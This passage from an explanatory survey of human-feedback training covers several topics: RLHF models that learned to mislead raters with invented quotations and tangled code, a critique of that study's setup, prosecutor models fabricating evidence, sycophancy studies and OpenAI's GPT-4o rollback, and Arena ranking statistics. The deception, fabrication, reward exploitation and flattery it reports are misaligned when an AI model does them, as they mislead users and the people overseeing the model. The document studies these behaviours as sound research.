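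The false positive rates come from questions that both models got wrong, about 100 per setting. The sample is small, but the increases of 18 to 24 points are too large to put down to chance. Error rates rose for more than 70% of raters on QuALITY and for nine of the ten on APPS, so a few gullible raters don't explain the increases. Raters also put in at least as much effort with the tuned models, using the full three minutes on QuALITY and spending slightly longer on the tuned model's programs.

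The starting model also made up evidence, but less convincingly than the tuned model. When asked about open-access publishing, the tuned model supported a wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The tuned model's wrong arguments were also more consistent, whereas the starting model sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other.

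On APPS, the tuned model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on the tests they wrote themselves. In one case, its program passed 27% of the dataset's tests but every test the rater wrote. The starting model's program passed 58%, but was laid out clearly enough for the rater to find its mistake.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward and had people judge 160 of the questions. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled raters far less. But approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because training did not reward the QuALITY model for explaining its answers well, which left raters unsure. A developer who looked only at approval would have preferred the models trained on the flawed proxies, even though the models trained on the true reward were right more often.

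### Faults in the training set-up

Wen and colleagues presented their results as the outcome of a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), after inspecting the code and re-running part of the experiment. They had meant to build on the work, but noticed that their tuned models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

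This probably happened because the code cut the stories to 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question, and in about 86–88% of examples they did not. The reward model was given only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could not tell an accurate quotation from an invented one. The paper does not mention that the stories were cut or that the reward model did not receive them.

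In the toy model, these faults make $\sigma_q$ tiny. A language model that can't find the right answer can improve little except by producing more convincing arguments, and a reward model that can't check those arguments will reward it for them. The faults would therefore inflate the effect Wen and colleagues were trying to measure.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the QuALITY experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, which meant switching to Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 can't process texts that long. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

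This is good evidence that the faults prevented the model from becoming more accurate, but weaker evidence about whether it misleads people, because the re-run had no human raters. A model that is right 72% of the time could still argue more persuasively than before when it is wrong, and those are the cases the false positive rate measures. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model would generally have to exploit the reward model before it could mislead people, which is plausible. But reward and accuracy could rise together even if some of the reward came from persuasion.

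Chandna and colleagues made several changes at once, so they also tried the new model and prompts with the old shortened stories. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the combination of rising reward and falling accuracy had already disappeared. They take this as a sign that the original result was fragile. However, accuracy had barely fallen in the original experiment, whose main finding was that approval rose without an improvement in correctness. If reward rose in this test while accuracy stayed flat, the result would still resemble that finding. The new prompts also described a check on whether each quotation appears in the story, which may have made inventing evidence less rewarding. The researchers couldn't separate the effects of the new model and the new prompts because their computing budget was limited.

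Chandna and colleagues didn't re-run the other two settings. The task-specific reward model also lacks access to the story, so there is little reason to expect that result to hold up better. The programming experiment is less affected. About a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit and were cut off at the end, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But the reward came from running tests, and they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the effect there.

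### The reply and what survives

The original researchers replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique posted on LessWrong. They say the reward models' flaws were intrinsic to the design, which they describe as a "model organism", a deliberately constructed example of a problem that researchers want to study. They still consider the deception of human raters unintended because they didn't tell any model to deceive people, train it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. On the shortened inputs, they say that popular training software commonly truncates text and that many companies can't afford to train on long inputs.

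The point about intention is fair, since a flawed reward is different from an instruction to deceive. The claim of realism is less convincing. The raters had the story, even if only for three minutes, and could look up a suspicious quotation, which a reward model without the story can't do. Limits on raters' time also don't explain why the language model should see only a tenth of the text it has to answer questions about. Some developers may well train this way, but calling it standard is an overstatement, and readers of the paper couldn't have known about it. One commenter on the post notes that other papers often cite the result as a natural example of misalignment.

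The human results are still valid for the models that the raters saw, whether or not a sensible developer would have trained them that way. Those models were no more accurate than before, but raters approved of them more, so an evaluation based on approval would have shown progress. The experiment shows that approval can rise without any gain in correctness, even when raters are paid, screened and have a financial reason to be right.

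How often and how strongly ordinary RLHF has this effect is disputed. The QuALITY figures are a poor guide. The APPS figures are more credible, but they come from ten raters and from a reward that the researchers built to be as easy to satisfy as a rater's own tests. As of late 2026, no one appears to have repeated the human study with its faults fixed. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

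### Newer experiments on persuasion

In two studies from October 2026, researchers instead trained models to persuade. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A small language model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and a larger one played the juror. The only substantial reward was how far the juror's belief moved towards conviction over three rounds.

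When the juror started at a 10% chance of conviction, 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main prosecutor models. The model went from inventing about one claim of evidence per case to inventing more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication.

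Some of the fabrication was probably not deliberate. When Wei and colleagues showed a prosecutor model the evidence and asked whether a fabricated claim was true, versions from later in training were worse at recognising the fabrication, even though the fabrications had become easier to spot. The large model that played the juror also identified the fabrications in a separate step, so it could find many of them when that was its task, although it may not have had the same information in both roles.

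The best trade-off between persuasion and honesty came from penalizing dishonest strategies while also giving the model advice on legitimate ones and a few clean demonstrations. Training the model to detect fabrications didn't reliably help by itself. The juror was a language model, so these results don't show how people would react. The model was also rewarded for persuasion from the start, whereas a reward model in ordinary RLHF is supposed to track quality.

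Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested real people and found a much smaller effect. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had changed readers' minds more than the other. 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues from one of these versions of the model, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source. The model trained on persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the conspiracy-trained model. The final stage, a form of preference tuning, added only 0.03.

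So training on evidence of what persuades people doesn't automatically make a model more persuasive. But the final stage used a relative of DPO on a fixed set of arguments, so the model couldn't try new ones and learn which worked. In Wei's experiment, the model kept generating new arguments and receiving scores for them, which gave it far more opportunity to discover a listener's weaknesses. Dalmiere and colleagues also measured changes of opinion on questions such as whether to keep the penny, which have no gold label that could be used to distinguish readers who were misled from those who heard a good argument.

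## Agreement and flattery

Chatbot users judge answers to their own questions, and many of those questions are partly about themselves, such as whether their essay is any good or whether they were right in an argument with a friend. This gives them reasons other than accuracy to like an answer. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. Agreement alone isn't sycophancy, because a model should agree with a user who is right.

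### Sycophancy in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a regression that predicts which answer crowd workers preferred:

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

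Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if they have the same amount, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors of whether an answer was preferred, though an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. No feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers would be preferred at most about 56% of the time.

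Optimisation can magnify even a preference this mild. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that initially wrote the two answers equally often could end up writing the agreeable one 92% of the time.

As Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's opinion and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers, some kinds of sycophancy became less common. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

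"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether a reward model would prefer flattery to truth, using 266 misconceptions such as the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the correction lacked reasons and the researchers had used a similar reward model to select the best of 4,096 sycophantic answers. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

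Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, so the experiment is better evidence that raters miss errors than that they enjoy flattery.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates warranted from unwarranted agreement in three datasets. A language model labelled each claim a user made as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and scored how far each answer agreed with the claim. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed more than the other answer, minus how often it agreed less.

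| | Anthropic's data | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Crowd workers playing the user | Real users of the site | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the simple explanation that raters reward flattery. A model could still learn from such data that agreement is rewarded in general. Arena's figure of 23.4% for users who are wrong about a moral or personal matter is worrying, and is consistent with the idea that people are lenient towards answers that excuse their own conduct.

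But the two answers in an Arena vote usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may also have been better in other ways. The figure could also be imprecise, because the analysis includes any category with more than 100 pairs, and with so few pairs the margin of error would be about 13 points either way.

Using an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Small Llama models trained on these criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite criteria. This difference is small, and the researchers chose the values because they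 seemed likely to produce it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and started withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

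OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the problem that signal caused.

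Before the launch, OpenAI had three relevant kinds of evidence:

- Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and sycophancy was not explicitly among their complaints.

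OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch process did not include a test for it. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

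The A/B test probably measured whether users liked the model, as intended. OpenAI's mistake was to treat this as evidence that the model was better for them. OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to measure its success, so if users liked flattery, training would have encouraged it and the evaluation would have counted it as an improvement.

User feedback also helped expose the problem after the launch. A click on one answer may not capture a pattern that becomes obvious over several conversations. OpenAI published no figures for the test results or for how many people the update harmed.

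OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily.

### How flattery affects people and their ratings

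In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later measured both what people thought of sycophantic answers and how the answers affected them. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being someone whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows the difference the sycophantic version made, in points on a seven-point scale.

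| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the answers that made them less willing to make amends. Telling them the reply came from an AI lowered their ratings but didn't protect them from its influence. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those the reply had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had endorsed.

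In the live chats, however, nobody independently established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot. Part of the gap could therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, not from flattery making them less willing.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot made participants no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict than a conversation with the neutral one did, and no worse at taking that person's perspective. Blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found depended on the critical chatbot.

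The same team followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a sycophantic chatbot consistently felt better understood and found the conversations more helpful than those with a neutral one. They also reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small and the measure was exploratory. But if the effect is real, OpenAI's plan to weigh long-term satisfaction may not solve the problem, because satisfaction with the sycophantic chatbot stayed high throughout.

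When another 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The choice of chatbot therefore reflected several qualities, which more specific questions could have measured separately.

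In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared approval with performance on standard tests. They tested GPT-5.4-mini in its default state and with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Without that pressure, the versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test.

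Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the default, and people also rated the objective version less respectful and less trustworthy. The policy questions had no correct answers, so the ratings don't show that people prefer falsehoods. The objective version may also have been blunter, and people can dislike bluntness without wanting flattery. In a separate study, 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on their emails, and the quality of the final drafts didn't differ detectably between versions.

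The strongly sycophantic version was no more popular than the default. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) even found that extra sycophancy reduced approval. About 1,500 people made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided after talking to an ordinary chatbot, after talking to a more sycophantic one, or without a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it.

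In a study by Conlon and Schwardmann, advice from an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between them. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected chatbot advice to push people further in the direction they were already leaning. The ordinary chatbot also made decisions more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. People seem to have picked up useful information from it despite its slant. With a more sycophantic chatbot, the two groups were about as far apart as without advice, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

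These findings are compatible if approval rises with agreement up to a point and then levels off or falls. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation users like best. Developers would then have little reason to make models more sycophantic, but they would lose users' approval if they made them much less so. The tasks also matter, because people may find it easier to accept contrary advice about an investment than about a quarrel with a friend, where feelings are more easily hurt.

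### Testing for sycophancy

A targeted sycophancy test asks a model the same question several times and changes only what the user claims to think. Sharma and colleagues built one of the standard sets, SycophancyEval. In its feedback test, a model comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematics solution, first without knowing the user's opinion. The user then adds "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem", and a second model judges whether the new comments are more positive than the first ones. A simple score is

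$$\text{feedback sycophancy} = p_{\text{like}} - p_{\text{dislike}}$$

where each $p$ is the share of cases in which the comments became more positive. The poem is the same each time, so its quality cancels out and nobody has to decide whether it is good. For factual questions, the test measures how much accuracy falls when the user suggests a wrong answer, which does require a gold label.

Naveed and Fain ran these and similar tests on GPT-5.4-mini:

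| Test | Default | Told to be objective |
|---|---|---|
| More positive after "I really like" | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| More positive after "I really dislike" | 2.2% | 7.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated view on questions about language research (50% is neutral) | 71.7% | 54.8% |
| Clears the user of blame whichever side of a conflict the user describes | 24.6% | 19.4% |

On feedback, the default version scores 92.5 points and the objective version 58.1, so instructions reduced the effect, but it remained large. The version told to be strongly sycophantic scored slightly lower than the default on feedback even though it gave in far more often on facts, so one test can't replace the others.

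It is also sometimes reasonable for a model to change its answer in response to a user's opinion. A user who dislikes a poem may want to hear about its faults, and a model that tells each side in a conflict that they are blameless may be right both times.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement, and labelled in advance whether each claim deserved correction. The 14 models they tested included GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none from late 2026. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. On average, models agreed inappropriately in 34.2% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

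Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the sycophancy rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. Tests without a profile may therefore understate sycophancy in assistants that remember their users. But the profiles were synthetic and the messages were designed to elicit sycophancy, so these rates don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

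Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models by sending each the same 30 decisions twice, once with each leaning, and comparing the arguments in the replies. They found no trend towards greater sycophancy in newer models.

People can detect sycophancy when researchers ask about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic more than two standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots. Most couldn't tell the chatbots' response styles apart when interviewers asked an open question about differences, and they rated both highly for helpfulness and reliability. The wording of the question may explain only part of this contrast, since the chatbots may not have differed by the same amount in the two studies.

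## From individual votes to a public ranking

Missed errors and preferences for longer answers and for agreement all affect individual votes. Combining the votes into a ranking adds problems that would remain even if every voter were careful and unbiased. Arena is the obvious place to study these problems because it is the best-known ranking of this kind and has released a lot of its data. It opened in 2023 and had collected more than 5 million votes by February 2026.

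### What happens to a vote

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets side-by-side answers from two models, whose names are hidden until after the vote. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models before picking the better answer, declaring a tie or voting that "both are bad". Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed about 128,000 of these votes on English prompts from 2024 and 2025. Voters picked a winner about 69% of the time, declared a tie in 17% of votes and rejected both answers in 15%.

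Arena chooses which models voters compare. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gives publicly available models a roughly equal chance of appearing, but lets Arena show new or leading ones more often. Arena reweights the votes so that these choices don't bias the scores. It also discards some votes, including those where an answer revealed which model wrote it. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous.

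The remaining votes go into a Bradley–Terry regression, which finds the strength scores that make the observed results most likely. Each win counts twice, and each tie counts as one win for each model. The regression estimates only relative strength, so a "both are bad" vote can't lower both models' scores and can at most count as a tie.

Arena reports strengths on a scale borrowed from chess. If one model beats another with probability $p$, the gap between their scores is

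$$\text{gap} = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

so 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. Only the gaps mean anything, and Arena fixes the score of one reference model by convention.

Each score has a confidence interval, and Arena uses the intervals to give every model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Here is an invented example:

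| Model | Score | Interval | Rank by score | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,503 | 1,495–1,511 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1,493 | 1,485–1,501 | 2 | 1–3 |
| C | 1,483 | 1,475–1,491 | 3 | 2–3 |

Comparing two models' score intervals directly is safer than following Arena's guidance to readers, which counts models as tied if their ranges of ranks overlap. A's score interval lies entirely above C's, so A is very probably better, but the guidance counts them as tied because both could be second.

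### How many votes are enough

Suppose voters prefer one model to another with true probability $0.5+\delta$. With $n$ votes, the observed win rate has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The usual test, at the 5% level, declares a difference when the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true rate has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out. This gives

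$$\delta = (1.96+0.84)\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx \frac{1.96}{\delta^2}$$

The second 1.96 is a coincidence. For a 90% chance of success, it becomes 2.63.

| True win rate | Gap in score | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 70 | 200 | 260 |

These are votes with a winner. If only 69% of votes have one, it takes about 7,100 battles to detect a 52% win rate.

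The figures also assume that every vote compares the two models directly. On Arena, each model mostly meets other opponents, and the regression estimates the difference between the two from those results. If the opponents are about equally strong and their scores are already known exactly, detecting a 14-point gap takes about 9,800 votes for each of the two models, which is four times as many votes in total as a direct contest would take.

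Arena lists a model once its score has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. For 1,000 votes that pick a winner, the confidence interval works out to about 22 points either way. That is enough to place a model in roughly the right part of the table, but not to rank it against models with similar scores.

Many comparisons are much easier than this. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) looked at pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes between them. In the median pair, the stronger model won about 82% of the time, and 26 votes would have been enough to detect the difference with 90% power. But in 17.6% of pairs, the stronger model won no more than 60% of the time. Such pairs typically need hundreds of votes, and they matter most to anyone choosing between the best few models. On a similar platform for code, where voters can run the programs,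 41% of pairs were this close.

Lee also asks whether evaluators can use fewer votes by choosing prompts better. They can when a few kinds of prompt reveal most of the difference between the models, because they can collect a few votes on every kind and then use the rest on the revealing ones. But Lee finds that on Arena the difference is usually spread thinly over all kinds of prompt, in which case no way of allocating the votes helps much.

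Lee argues that differences between models are easier to detect on MT-Bench, a set of 80 prepared questions, than on Arena because results vary less from one prompt to another. The reported margins don't clearly support this. The median win rate was about 79% on MT-Bench and 82% on Arena, and the most closely matched tenth of model pairs had smaller margins on MT-Bench. However, the two datasets cover different models, so this comparison isn't a fair test of Lee's claim.

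Lee's practical advice is still sound. When a test with a few hundred votes finds no significant difference, the models may be equally good, or the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

### When a few votes decide first place

The top of a ranking can depend on a handful of votes, even when the ranking draws on tens of thousands. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. They couldn't try every possible set, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to check that the order had changed. Refitting confirms the changes the method finds, but the method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the leader.

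| Data | Results removed to change the leader | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Arena, verdicts by a language model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 past another into first place. In those votes, it had lost to much weaker models, which ranked 43rd and 45th.

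Upsets like these have unusual influence because each result in a Bradley–Terry regression affects a model's score in proportion to how surprising it was. A loss that had only a 5% chance has almost twice the effect of a loss in an even match. Even so, removing one such loss from a model with 5,000 votes raises its score by only about a sixth of a point. So two votes could change the leader only because the top two models were already almost level, probably within a point of each other.

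This makes the result less alarming than it sounds. Huang and colleagues also chose the most damaging votes on purpose, and removing two at random would almost never have the same effect. The sensible conclusion is that first place was a tie. Confidence intervals are supposed to reveal ties, but they don't always. Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where the intervals indicated a single leader, which lost that status when they removed a small share of the votes.

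The paper suggests that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert raters and carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also had only six models, and its leader may have been further ahead. The paper's analysis shows that how fragile a ranking is depends on the size of the gap between models.

Some votes contain almost no information. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined about 136,000 Arena votes from 2025 and found more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". Voters chose a winner in 79% of these cases, although the responses often differed very little. If a tenth of all votes were coin tosses, a true win rate of 55% would appear as 54.5%, and detecting the lead would take about 23% more votes. Random votes of this kind make a ranking less precise without favouring any model.

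Deliberate manipulation is more worrying because it does favour someone. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that a few hundred rigged votes out of 1.7 million could significantly change the top of Arena's ranking. Other researchers found that an attacker can accurately identify which model wrote an anonymous answer, which undermines the blind vote. To defend against manipulation, Arena filters anomalous voters, and researchers have proposed authentication and limits on how often someone can vote.

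### When voters want different things

A ranking also assumes that the models have a single order. Suppose three equally large groups of voters compare models A, B and C. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. When comparing two models, each voter picks the one their group ranks higher 80% of the time. A then beats B in 60% of votes, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%, so no single ranking agrees with all three results.

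In the pooled votes, A beats B 60% of the time, because two of the three groups prefer A:

$$\frac{0.8+0.8+0.2}{3}=0.6$$

By the same reasoning, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. Bradley–Terry scores can't represent a cycle like this, so all three models get the same score. Someone reading the leaderboard would think the models were interchangeable, even though every group has a clear favourite. More votes wouldn't help, because the problem comes from describing each model with one number.

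The order can also change when someone adds a copy of an existing model. If an identical copy of C joins and all pairs meet equally often, A has twice as many matches against a model it tends to lose to, and B has twice as many against a model it tends to beat. B's average win rate rises to 53% and A's falls to 47%, which puts B first and A last even though nobody's opinion of any model has changed.

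Maximal lotteries, a method from the theory of voting, avoid both problems. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply them to language models in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. Let $M_{ij}$ be the share of votes that model $i$ wins against model $j$, minus the share it loses. Instead of a ranking, the method produces a probability $p_i$ of using each model, such that

$$\sum_i p_i M_{ij} \ge 0 \quad\text{for every model } j$$

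A model drawn at random with these probabilities therefore wins at least half the time, on average, against any fixed opponent. If one model beats every other, it gets a probability of 1. In the three-group example, each model gets a third. Adding a copy of C splits C's third between the two copies and leaves the probabilities of A and B unchanged.

The method's weakness is that a small change in who votes can have a large effect. If the first group makes up 49% of voters and the other two split the rest equally, the lottery gives A and C about 49% each and B about 2%. If the first group grows to 51%, A beats both rivals in the pooled votes and gets 100%, so C's share falls from about 49% to zero.

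Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximise the win rate in whichever group is worst off. In the example, the robust lottery chooses each model a third of the time, regardless of group sizes. In every group, it wins at least 30% of the time against the toughest opponent, while always using A guarantees only 20%.

They also tried both methods on real Arena votes, divided into four groups by the language of the prompt. The ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust version spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4, which substantially raised the win rate in the worst-off language group.

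A lottery over models has no obvious use for someone who wants one chatbot. The models with a non-zero probability are probably more useful, as a list of reasonable candidates. Even a robust lottery protects only the groups that the analyst defined.

Arena's overall ranking also depends on the mix of prompts. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the prompts in their data concerned software development and AI, and that the order of the models changed with the topic. The overall ranking therefore partly reflects programmers' preferences. Since November 2025, Arena has also published separate rankings for eight occupational fields and for expert-level prompts, though each is based on fewer votes.

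In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. With Bradley–Terry scores, the average correlation between a person's ranking and the overall one was only 0.04. With Elo ratings, which start every model at the same score and adjust it after each vote, the correlation was 0.43. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide to what most individuals prefer.

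Small samples would produce low correlations even if everyone had the same tastes. The average user contributed 59 prompts, spread over as many as 20 models, so a typical personal ranking is based on about six appearances per model. The Elo and Bradley–Terry results also came from the same votes. If the Elo correlation is 0.43, those votes contain a shared order, and noise has probably obscured most of it in the Bradley–Terry scores. Random samples of 59 votes from the whole pool would show how much disagreement to expect from chance alone.

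Fradkin and colleagues make up for the shortage of votes by estimating people's tastes for features of an answer, such as accuracy, length or use of tables, as well as for particular models. They then simulated a system that generates answers from ten models and picks one to show the user. The table shows the system's predicted win rate against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in the sample.

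| What the system knows | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| The prompt | 54% |
| The user's tastes | 55% |
| The prompt and the user's tastes | 65% |

If these estimates are right, the best single model therefore leaves much room for improvement. But they come from simulations, and the 65% figure assumes that the system knows each user's tastes exactly. After learning from 40 simulated votes, the system achieved 58% of the extra benefit of knowing the user. Generating ten answers is also expensive, and when the system had to choose a model before generating any answers, its win rate fell to 54% at best.

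On a smaller set of prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers beat its ordinary ones 68% of the time when the prompt described the user's tastes. Much of the disagreement between voters may therefore be about qualities a user can ask for, which weakens the case for choosing a different model for each person.

### When voters' standards rise

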